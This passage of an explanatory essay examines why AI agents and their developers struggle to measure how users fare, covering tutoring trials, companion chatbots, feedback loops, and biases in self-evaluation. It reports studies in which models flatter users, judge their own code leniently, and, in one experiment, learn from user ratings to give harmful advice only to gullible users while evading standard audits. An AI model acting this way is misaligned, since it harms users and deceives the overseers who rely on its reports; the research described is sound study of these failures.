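The therapist who watched survivors of violence panic during a group exercise could see their faces and noticed when they stopped coming. An *AI agent*, an AI system that pursues tasks over many steps, usually has only the words people type or say to it. If it advises, teaches or supports people, its developer can search millions of conversations for signs of harm, which no practitioner could do. But nearly all of that record comes from the conversations themselves, and researchers found most of the harms described so far in police files, court records and death certificates.

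### What the agent and its developer can see

During a conversation, an agent works from the text so far and whatever the developer has stored about the user. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes the current memory system of its assistant Claude. Claude adds topics to its memory during a chat and uses them in later ones. By default it does not store sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs. Users can choose to include these, but Claude still does not store criminal history. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users can also delete entries or open an incognito chat, which adds nothing to memory.

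These are sensible privacy rules, but they exclude much of what an evaluator would want to know. Suppose a man who has just left prison asks Claude every week for advice on staying out of trouble. Researchers judged the prison visits by whether teenagers offended again, but under these rules Claude can't record in its memory whether this man does. That information may be in his old conversations, but only if he mentioned it.

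OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. An email about an exam result or a job offer could occasionally reveal how a user fared. But ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail, and temporary chats create no memories. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and memories to improve its models if the user leaves a setting on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, where schools and clinics might hold records of how people did later.

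An agent can learn through memory, which changes how it treats one user, or through training, which can change how it treats everyone. Neither requires the developer to find out whether anyone was better off. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a system that builds memories from many past conversations in the background. OpenAI tests it on whether ChatGPT recalls useful facts, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. In one example, a memory that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes a memory that the user went to Singapore in July 2026. The passing of the date is enough to trigger that change. If the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the memory could record a trip that did not happen. If she had planned to stop drinking in July, the same kind of update could record that she had stopped, even if she hadn't.

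A chat log is still a better record of a session than most practitioners keep. In the study by Hatfield and colleagues, most therapists' notes did not mention a marked worsening in the client's score, whereas a log contains everything the user and the agent wrote. But Cabot's counselors visited the boys' homes and schools, and heard about some trouble the boys would not have mentioned themselves.

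### Better practice and worse exams

In the most useful experiment on this problem, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) gave nearly a thousand high school math students either no AI or one of two tutors built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. "GPT Base" worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" had extra instructions to protect learning, for example by withholding direct answers. After the practice sessions, all the students took an exam without AI. The table also includes exam results in standard deviations from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials that lists 839 students for this one.

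| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI | Exam difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | −0.19 |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | −0.01 |

If exam scores follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.19 puts the average GPT Base student at about the 42nd percentile of students who had no AI. Bastani and colleagues found that students tried to use GPT Base as a crutch during practice. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, they relied on it to solve the problems and did not learn the underlying concepts well enough for the exam.

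An agent's own record would have ended with the practice sessions, where both tools looked excellent. Students using GPT Tutor did better than those using GPT Base, both in practice and on the exam. Both groups also got higher practice grades than students without AI, but that advantage did not carry over to the exam. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice grades without any visible gain on the exam, so even the safer tool's record would have greatly exaggerated how much students learned.

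A human teacher is better placed to learn about late outcomes of this sort because she usually marks the exam, but she would still struggle to identify the cause. Detecting a drop of 0.19 standard deviations with 80% power requires about 2 × 7.85 / 0.19² ≈ 435 students in each group, and more if classmates tend to resemble one another. A class of 30 is far too small. The developer could easily find enough students but doesn't have their exam papers.

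Some developers do measure learning. *ALEKS* is an online learning platform owned by the publisher McGraw Hill, and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used its existing logs to study the effect of generative AI on mathematics. The study concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. A company that recorded only the time would have mistaken the time saved for greater efficiency. The study did not assign students at random, so it is weaker evidence than the GPT-4 experiment, and four of its authors work for McGraw Hill. Still, it suggests that developers could notice this kind of harm if they measured learning as well as completed work.

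Even a randomised trial can stop too early. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in British classrooms supervised LearnLM, an AI model for teaching, and approved the vast majority of its draft messages without edits. The paper reports immediate successes, but recommends following students for several months and giving them outside tests to find out whether those successes last. The trial may also have underestimated LearnLM's effect, because the same tutors worked both with and without it and may have used ideas they picked up from it in the sessions without it.

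Like a practitioner, a developer starts out without a comparison group. Its logs contain only people who used the agent, which is the top row of the table. People outside the logs may not be a clean comparison, since many of them use a rival company's chatbot.

### People who turn to a chatbot at a low point

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined the mood of emotional conversations. It covered 131,484 conversations, 2.9% of about 4.5 million, in which people wanted such things as personal advice, coaching, counseling or companionship. People who came for companionship were often dealing with persistent loneliness or existential dread, so they probably wrote to Claude at a bad time.

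Anthropic used software to rate the mood of users' messages on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). In conversations with at least six user messages, the researchers compared the first three with the last three. In coaching, counseling, companionship and personal advice, users typically ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic was reassured to see no clear downward spirals but did not claim a lasting benefit, because the study covered only the language in single conversations.

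That caution is right, since mood could have risen for other reasons. People who write at a low point will often feel a little better within the hour whatever they do. A simpler explanation, which Anthropic mentions in a footnote, is that people describe the problem first and then discuss it in more neutral language. Suppose a woman writes three angry messages about her sister, rated −0.5, and then three practical ones about what to say to her, rated 0. Her score rises by half a point even if she feels just as bad. The six-message minimum may matter too. It leaves out anyone who found the first replies upsetting and closed the window, although it also leaves out people who quickly got what they needed.

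A small rise in users' mood could also hide harm, if their mood would have risen more without the conversation. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but its design could not have detected it.

Regression to the mean affects an agent about as much as it affects a therapist, but the agent may have one advantage because many people also use it on ordinary days. A therapist first meets a client in a crisis and has to guess what the client is usually like. On the distress scale used earlier, with a mean of 50 and a correlation of 0.6, someone who scores 70 once can expect 62 next time. If that person's ten earlier scores average 52, the best prediction falls to about 53. If they average 70, it rises to about 69. A developer with a long history for each user could therefore predict much better who would recover anyway.

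To follow a person from an ordinary day into a crisis and out again, an AI agent's record would have to link that person's conversations over time. It would also need a measure of distress that works on messages about spreadsheets and recipes, and users who do not write mainly when they feel low. Anthropic's study did not analyze individual users, so it could not follow anyone in this way.

A record of a user's mood during conversations also leaves out what the user would otherwise have been doing. An app's log might show a man chatting happily every evening without showing that he used to spend those evenings with friends. A weekly hour with a therapist takes up much less of a client's time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This doesn't prove that the companionship is the cause, because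 someone who has already lost touch with his friends may take up a chatbot for that reason.

A randomised study can separate these explanations. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They monitored whether people did so each day. Earlier studies had lasted three to five weeks, and one had a control group who used AI and the internet as usual.

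The choice of control group determines what such a study measures. Comparing Replika with word games shows the effect of chatting instead of doing another daily pastime on a phone or computer. Comparing assigned chatting with people's normal habits shows the effect of adding it to their existing AI use, which may be heavy. Neither comparison shows what happens to someone who has relied on a companion for two years. Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about differences between the groups. Six of the seven hypotheses in Guingrich and Graziano's study concerned only the chatbot group, including one about whether lonelier people would come to see the chatbot as more human over time. Only the seventh directly compared people who had Replika with people who did not.

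### Users who leave and users who refuse to stop

A user can abandon a chatbot without telling anyone, and the developer may never learn why. A clinic can at least phone a client who misses an appointment. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people did what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

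Returning is an ambiguous sign. People come back to a useful product, but they also come back if their problem is unsolved or if they have begun to depend on the product. Imagine two versions of an agent that supports people with anxiety, each with 100 new users:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Did well and returned | 30 | 25 |
| Did well and left | 40 | 20 |
| Did badly and returned | 10 | 35 |
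| Did badly and left | 20 | 20 |
| All who returned | 40 | 60 |
| All who did well | 70 | 45 |

The return rate rises from 40% to 60%, while the share of users who do well falls from 70% to 45%. A developer who looked only at the return rate would keep the new version. One who read returning users' conversations would be more likely to notice the problem, since the share of those users doing well falls from 75% to 42%. But they would still not learn about the 40 people who left the old version because they had recovered.

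Ratings are also incomplete, because users give them before they know how things turned out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could disempower users, for instance by distorting their value judgments or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general. Ratings were lower when there were signs that an AI had actually distorted a user's judgments or actions, and users in those conversations often expressed regret. So a log captures some late harm, when users come back and describe it. But if a user gives a thumbs-up, later regrets taking the advice and never returns, the log has no record of her regret.

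People can also be wrong about how an AI tool has affected them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment with experienced software developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which each could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The developers knew how their own day had gone, but they had to guess how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

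METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools. In February 2026, METR (2026) published these results but warned that they were unreliable:

| Programmers | Time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten from the original study, measured again | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
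| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that more programmers now refused to take part, because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

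The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helped most. Suppose AI shortens 60 of 100 equally long tasks by 5% and the other 40 by 50%, an overall saving of 23%. If programmers withhold half of those 40, the saving on the remaining 80 tasks is 16%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low, and that AI likely sped up these programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it regards the data as very weak evidence for the size of the change. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to posts that present the result as an 18% productivity boost. He is right, because the estimate comes from ten people and its plausible range includes zero.

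Asking people directly gives much larger numbers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast. For March 2025, respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's experiment had found a slowdown in roughly the same months. The two results are compatible, because the survey covered different people and value is not the same as speed. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far earlier impressions had been from the measurements.

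Like the programmers who refused, people who depend heavily on a chatbot for comfort may be unwilling to do without it for a study. A trial would then miss the users whom the chatbot affects most, for better or worse. Only one family refused outright to take part in the Cambridge-Somerville study, but the boys had not yet met a counselor and had nothing to give up. Selective follow-up is a worse problem for an AI agent than for most practitioners, because users can leave more easily and those most attached to it may be the hardest to study.

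### Predictions that make themselves come true

An AI system that predicts how people will fare can change what happens to them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a medical model can harm patients and still predict well. In its example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But these tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

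These invented numbers show the result:

| | Survive six months if everyone is treated | Survive six months when the hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumors | 70 | 70 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumors | 50 | 30 |
| All 200 patients | 120 | 100 |

Researchers often measure models that predict survival by their *discrimination*, which is how well they separate patients who survive from those who don't. The usual score, called the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Here the model seems to improve even though twenty more patients die. Its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the additional deaths are among patients for whom it had already predicted a worse outcome.

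Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the score can't fall when a hospital that used to treat everyone starts withholding a helpful treatment from the group with the worse prognosis. The proof doesn't depend on a careful choice of numbers, but it assumes two kinds of patient and a treatment that never does harm. In simulations without the second assumption, they found that harmful models could still keep a good score.

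A second check, of the model's calibration, works better. A model is *calibrated* if, among patients whom it gives a 50% chance of survival, about half survive. The hospital's model predicted 50% for fast-growing tumors, and only 30% of those patients now survive, so this check would reveal that something had changed. It wouldn't show whether the change was good or bad. If doctors use a model to find patients at high risk of a heart attack and then prevent many of the attacks, fewer patients will have heart attacks than the model predicted. A hospital that withdrew that model for inaccuracy would lose a tool that saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes.

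Updating the model can remove even this warning. If the hospital retrains it on the new records, the model will correctly predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumors, and the case for withholding treatment will look stronger. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors deny ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, more of those patients may die. If the machines later improve, nobody will discover that such patients could now benefit.

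Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) criticise regulators on this point in an earlier version of the radiotherapy paper. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical AI calls for monitoring systems once they are in use, but that monitoring seems to focus on how well they predict.

A tutoring agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it predicts from a pupil's first answers that she will not cope with algebra, so it gives her easier problems. She never practises the harder ones and fails the algebra test. Anyone who checks will find that the prediction was right. Human teachers do this too, and the physician who spread typhoid while confirming his hunches was an extreme case. But if one teacher underestimates a pupil, the next may not, whereas an agent that applies the same rule to every such pupil produces no cases in which a pupil proves it wrong.

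### Millions of users and one model

An AI developer is much better placed than a practitioner to detect rare harms. Researchers need about 23,500 people in each group to detect a harm that raises the rate of a bad outcome from 0.1% to 0.2%. OpenAI describes a memory system for hundreds of millions of users. A developer with that many users could detect harms far too rare for any clinic to notice, if its records include the outcome and it has a fair comparison group.

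The same scale makes rare harms more important. A program that causes one extra bad outcome per 1,000 people would cause one in about every 31 caseloads the size of a Cambridge-Somerville counselor's. At the same rate, an agent with 100 million users would cause 100,000 such outcomes. A developer can't reasonably dismiss a harm as too rare to matter just because a counselor could.

More data also doesn't correct a biased measure. As with practitioners' pooled caseloads, a larger sample reduces chance error, but the record still lacks a comparison, starts when people are at a low point, and omits the users who left.

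Human practitioners differ, so if one counselor has a harmful habit, her colleagues' clients provide at least a rough comparison. When millions of people talk to the same model, they all encounter the same habits, so there is no such comparison among them. In the formula for pooling practitioners' judgments, any number of practitioners whose errors have a correlation of 1 count as only one, and copies of one model come close to that.

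An agent doesn't treat everyone identically, however. Developers release new versions, and the agent adapts its answers to what it remembers about each user, but neither kind of variation gives a fair comparison by itself. If a new version of a tutoring agent arrives in September, exam results may change because of the new school year rather than the new version. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the same warning about comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model. If an agent is blunter with people who have asked for blunt advice, those people may differ from other users in ways that affect how they fare. Comparing rival companies' chatbots has a similar weakness, because users choose which one to use.

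Chance variation is more useful. The same model can answer the same question differently, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the user. When two people in the same position ask whether to confront a brother, the model might encourage one and suggest that the other wait. This is close to random assignment, so with enough users a developer could compare what happened after each kind of answer. The log already contains the answers, but the developer would also have to find out how nearly everyone who asked was getting along with their brother some months later.

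## How an AI agent would interpret its own successes and failures

An agent with an incomplete record could still avoid a wrong conclusion if it allowed for what was missing. The language models inside today's agents can explain regression to the mean or survivorship bias, but explaining a fallacy is easier than noticing it in a set of cases. The graduate students who heard the flight instructors' story had studied regression, and none of them suggested it as an explanation.

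### Reading the evidence

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models the kind of task in which people tend to credit useless drugs. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed between 20 and 100 imaginary patients, and stated whether each had taken a treatment and whether each had recovered. The recovery rate was always the same with the treatment as without it. The model played a doctor or medical researcher and rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) through 50 (quite effective) to 100 (totally effective). The right answer was 0, but the models seldom gave it:

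| Model | Average rating | Answers of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 76 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 20.5% |

The models had data on both treated and untreated patients, so a missing comparison did not cause their error. They also were not relying on medical knowledge, since they rated invented treatments at least as highly as real ones.

The size of the error is less clear. The scale started at 0, so a merely unsure model could err only by crediting the treatment, and Carro and colleagues note that models may avoid extreme answers. They did not ask the models to reason step by step or include a human comparison group. All three models are several generations old. A current agent can write a short program to count the recoveries in each group, which should make this mistake easy to avoid, but a real record would usually have no untreated group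 to count.

A newer test uses a scenario, found in both *CausalT5k* (2026) and *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), in which a character points out that regression to the mean might explain a training program's apparent results. The researchers asked six models whether this reasoning was enough to determine if the program worked. All six said it was, although determining that would require a control group, and GPT-5.2 also invented a "ceiling effect". When the researchers explained the gap in the argument, between 50% and 83% of the models corrected their answer.

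This is a single scenario, and the models treated regression to the mean as the proven explanation when it was only a possible one. A proud practitioner would make the opposite mistake and credit the treatment. Still, an agent that mentions regression has not necessarily allowed for it correctly. No published study seems to have tested whether models make the practitioner's more obvious mistake, by showing them the notes of clients who arrived at a low point and asking whether the treatment helped.

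Expectations also influence how agents analyse data. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which four data-analysis agents examined medical records to find out whether a substance was harmful. The researchers kept the data the same but described the substance as alcohol in some runs and a vaccine in others. When the data contained a real harm, the agents built on Claude, Gemini and GLM reported it more often for alcohol than for the vaccine, by 84, 70 and 88 percentage points respectively. When the data contained no harm, they still reported harm more often for alcohol, by 24, 44 and 56 points.

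Some of this is defensible, because vaccines have a good safety record and a surprising result about one therefore deserves more doubt. But a gap of 70 points or more means that the agents usually missed a real harm when they expected none, or usually reported it only when they expected it. An agent that expects its own advice to help people might analyse its record the same way.

### Judging its own work

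Companies already have models review their own output, such as code that an agent has just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested about ten models on such tasks, the newest of which was GPT-5. In one test, a model wrote a fix for a software bug and rated how likely the fix was to be correct, from 0 to 10. The researchers then ran the software's own tests to see whether the fix worked.

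When the model rated fixes in a new session, as if someone else had submitted them, a working fix had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a broken one (an AUC of 0.99). When the model rated each fix in the same reply in which it wrote it, that chance fell to 89%. Rating in the same reply made the model more lenient, mostly toward broken fixes. Giving the models more room to reason did not reliably remove this leniency.

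Models judged a fix more leniently when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own turn. Telling a model that it had written the fix made little difference, so pride of authorship is a poor explanation for the leniency. An agent asked to judge advice it has just spent an hour giving is in the same lenient position. A new session that reads the transcript would probably be stricter, but it would know no more about what happened to the user afterwards.

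Reviewing a fix is different from explaining a failure. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, studied explanations using 100 failed exchanges between a person and an AI agent. They wrote each one so that the fault could lie with the agent or with something outside it, such as vague instructions from the user. Each model read every exchange twice, once in the role of the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, and had to choose one cause. Their results for four of the six models imply these shares:

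| Model | Blamed the user or circumstances, as the agent | Blamed the user or circumstances, as an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B (a small model) | 45% | 20% |

All six models made more excuses in the agent's role than in the auditor's. One study found this self-serving pattern in therapists, but its replication did not. Even in the agent's role, every model attributed most failures to the agent, and GPT-5.1 almost never blamed the user.

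This may reflect courtesy to customers more than sound judgment. In another 100 cases, where the other party was a second AI agent instead of a person, GPT-5.1 in the agent's role blamed outside causes for 55% of the failures. The exchanges also had no correct answer, so a model that always blames the agent may be wrong. If a user's depression worsens because his father has died, an agent that blames its own wording learns a false lesson. Like a counselor who decides that she delivered a program badly, an agent that blames one clumsy reply may never consider whether this kind of advice helps at all.

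*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) more directly compared 764 people with 800 agents built on Llama-3.3-70B, an older Meta model. Pairs of players made risky decisions together and then divided the credit or blame. The agents had a weaker tendency than the people to claim more credit for successes than blame for failures. However, the agents gave the middle answer on 74% of trials, so some of their apparent fairness may be a habit of giving noncommittal answers.

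None of these experiments tests how an AI explains its effects on people, because the failures in them were broken code, botched tasks and lost games. No one seems to have published a study in which researchers showed an agent the case of a user who got worse after taking its advice and asked the agent why.

### Training on approval

An agent can also acquire a bias before it has any record to interpret. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which makes the models more likely to produce the kinds of replies people rated as good. If approval is the measure of success, a harmful reply that pleases the user counts as a success.

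In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and some of them approved of replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was giving such replies. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded them, the model learned to recognize those users from details such as a gullible character, and gave everyone else proper advice.

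The model's written reasoning also changed, almost always justifying the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even in cases the researchers wrote to make this as difficult as possible. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning induced by training. It reads like a practitioner's sincere account of why a damaging program is good for clients, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Another model simulated the users, so the experiment shows that training on user approval can have these effects, but not how often it does in practice.

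Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied real people and the commercial models of 2025. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer in 51% of these cases that he or she was not at fault.

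In the more realistic of the two experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one the researchers had adjusted to be less sycophantic. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7. Afterward, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to try to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also rated its replies 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

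So people would have rated the version that left them less inclined to make peace more highly. The study measured what people intended to do, not what they did. It also can't show that the flattered users were wrong about their conflicts, because nobody heard the other side, and some of them may have owed no apology. But a developer who relied on ratings would have chosen the sycophantic version without learning whether those users were wrong.

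*Who's in Charge?* measured how often ordinary conversations with AI could disempower users. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carried this risk. Usually the AI had agreed too readily with what the user already believed, rather than inventing something. Milder problems were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

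Users gave lower ratings when they came to regret what they had done. But they gave higher ratings than average when the AI seemed to have given them a false belief, and most of these users still held the belief. Ratings are therefore a particularly bad guide to harms that users don't notice.

The researchers also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores replies during training in place of a human rater. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each, and had the preference model score them. The model had been trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, but its top-scoring answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. Choosing answers this way did not reduce the problem, though choosing them by raw user ratings might have made it much worse.

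### Lessons from past cases

Many agents now write short lessons for themselves after a task and read them before the next one. This could help an agent learn from failure, but it can also lead the agent to turn a single piece of bad luck into a rule.

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this on 11 models, including some of the newest. In each of 256 imaginary office tasks, an agent could use either of two tools. One had worked in 80–93% of past runs and the other in 50–70%. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, and wrote a lesson. A new session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run. It had the full record of both tools and information about the failure, so the lesson added nothing new about how reliable the tools were.

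One more failure should hardly matter when a tool has worked in 264 of 300 runs, because it lowers the success rate only from 88.0% to 87.7%. Yet the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in its memory, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note. The models differed greatly, as Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

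Part of the effect may have been reasonable caution. It was about four times as large when the agents were not told that failures were independent, and in those cases a recent failure could have meant that the tool had broken. Lucky successes with the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices. These agents therefore overreacted to failure, whereas a practitioner with one-sided attribution explains it away. But an agent can still do harm by giving up a good method after one bad case, like the therapist who drops a new method after three bad cases.

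Suppose an agent advises people after a breakup. With approach A, 70% of them do well, and with approach B, 60%. The agent starts with A, but if its first user does badly, it writes a lesson to avoid A and uses B from then on. Most people do well with B, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider. If 1,000 counselors each followed this rule, about 300 would end up with the worse approach. If one agent pooled its lessons across a million users, there would be a 30% chance that nearly all of them got the worse approach, in which case about 100,000 fewer would do well. Trying each approach on ten people before choosing would reduce that chance only to about 24%, and trying each on 100 people would reduce it to about 6%.

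An error can also spread from one lesson to the next. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents follow stored experience closely, so flawed records lead to flawed work on later tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from a further step, in which the flawed work produces a new lesson with the same error. Deleting the original lesson would then no longer remove the error.

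*Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to list a user's software projects with more than 100 stars (a measure of popularity). The correct answer was that there were none. The agent stored the lesson that it should answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks, it retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A" even though suitable projects existed, and it failed all eight attempts at each task. The researchers then changed how the agent wrote its lessons. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the numbers, and the agent succeeded every time. The researchers had made two changes at once, so it is unclear which one helped. They could spot the bad lesson because every task had an answer key, but there is no answer key for advice about a breakup.

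More experience does not protect an agent from this problem. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models with outdated experience. The experience lost much of its value whether the agents kept it in the conversation, in notes or as reusable programs. Agents that had used a tool more often also relied more on what they remembered. An agent that remembers its users faces a similar risk. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent recommended the option that fitted its memory of the user, even though it acknowledged that the alternative had better numbers.

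### An adviser with no ego

An AI agent would probably judge itself more fairly than a practitioner does. It has no career to protect and has not spent years believing in a program. Its developer can instruct it to count every failure, and outsiders can test it in ways that no therapist would accept.

Having no career to protect probably helps an AI agent, which fits the Llama agents' small bias toward claiming credit and GPT-5.1's readiness to take the blame. But much of what misleads practitioners has nothing to do with vanity. A modest counselor can still be fooled by regression to the mean or by not hearing from clients who left. The models that favored their own code and found what they expected in medical data also had no self-esteem to defend. Vitali and Banaji (2026) found in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used statistics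 about men and women to guess which of two people was a doctor, then condemned a person who did the same. People do this too, though less strongly. The models may have learned both habits from human writing.

An agent's developer, however, does have something to lose. Cheng and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to reduce flattery if it keeps people coming back. A company can train an agent to serve that interest, even though the agent gains nothing from it.

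Instructions to be fair help some models more than others. Nakayashiki tried two ways of improving the lessons. One added a note that a single outcome does not show whether a decision was right. The other used the same neutral instructions after success and failure, and invited the model to say if nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent chose the worse tool after a chance failure:

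| Model | Usual instructions | With the added note | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues report that telling agents to be objective about a failure typically produced defensive justifications. Training worked better. On financial questions where the true cause of each failure was known, a small model they had trained to argue both sides identified the cause 71% of the time, compared with 55% for a much larger model without that training. The small model's answer still changed in 12% of cases depending on whose failure it was said to be.

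If someone has labeled the failures in a log, an ordinary program could count them without any judgment by the agent. But if the label is a thumbs-down, the count will leave out users who were pleased even though they were harmed.

The strongest of the three advantages is that an AI agent can be audited. Nakayashiki sent nearly 124,000 requests to the 11 models in one day, for $543, often changing only one note between requests. Nobody could send the same client to the same therapist twice with one detail changed. An auditor could use this method to test whether an agent explains the same bad outcome differently when it gave the advice itself.

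Audits can miss problems, however. The model that Williams and colleagues had trained to exploit 2% of its users did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Khullar and colleagues warn that a model can look like a reliable judge when researchers test it on prepared examples, but then be lenient with work it has just produced. An audit of how an agent explains what happened to its users would also need correct explanations for comparison. To supply them, the auditors would have to know how those users would have fared without the agent's advice.

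## Building comparisons and full follow-up into practice

Neither an auditor nor a counselor can find out how one person would have fared without help, but practitioners and developers can set up a comparison group, trace everyone who started and decide in advance what will count as failure. Each step corrects some blind spots and leaves others:

| Step | What it corrects | What can still go wrong |
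|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots for scarce places | No comparison, regression to the mean, natural recovery | Too few clients, or clients who go missing |
| Waiting lists and staggered starts | The same, until everyone has started | Harm that appears later |
| Tracing everyone who entered | Selective follow-up, survivorship | No comparison |
| Writing down failure criteria beforehand | One-sided attribution | No comparison, or criteria that omit the harm |
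| Assessment by outsiders | Wishful judgments by staff | No comparison |

### Lotteries, waiting lists and staggered starts

When a program has more applicants than places, some people will go without it whatever the staff do. If the staff draw lots for the places, they get a comparison group with almost no extra work. They can admit urgent cases first and draw lots among the rest, but the result will apply only to the people in the draw. Someone outside the program should run the draw, since some agencies in the New Jersey trial of prison visits ignored the assignments.

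Suppose 120 people apply each year for 60 places filled by a random draw, and the program lowers the share who do well from 65% to 55%. On average, 33 of the 60 people in the program will do well, compared with 39 of the 60 outside it. The margin of error on that ten-point gap is about 17 points, so one year's draw can't establish the harm. The staff would need about 370 people in each group, so they would have to repeat the draw for about six years or run it in six offices for one year.

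The program group should also include winners who never turned up, for the same reason it should include people who left early.

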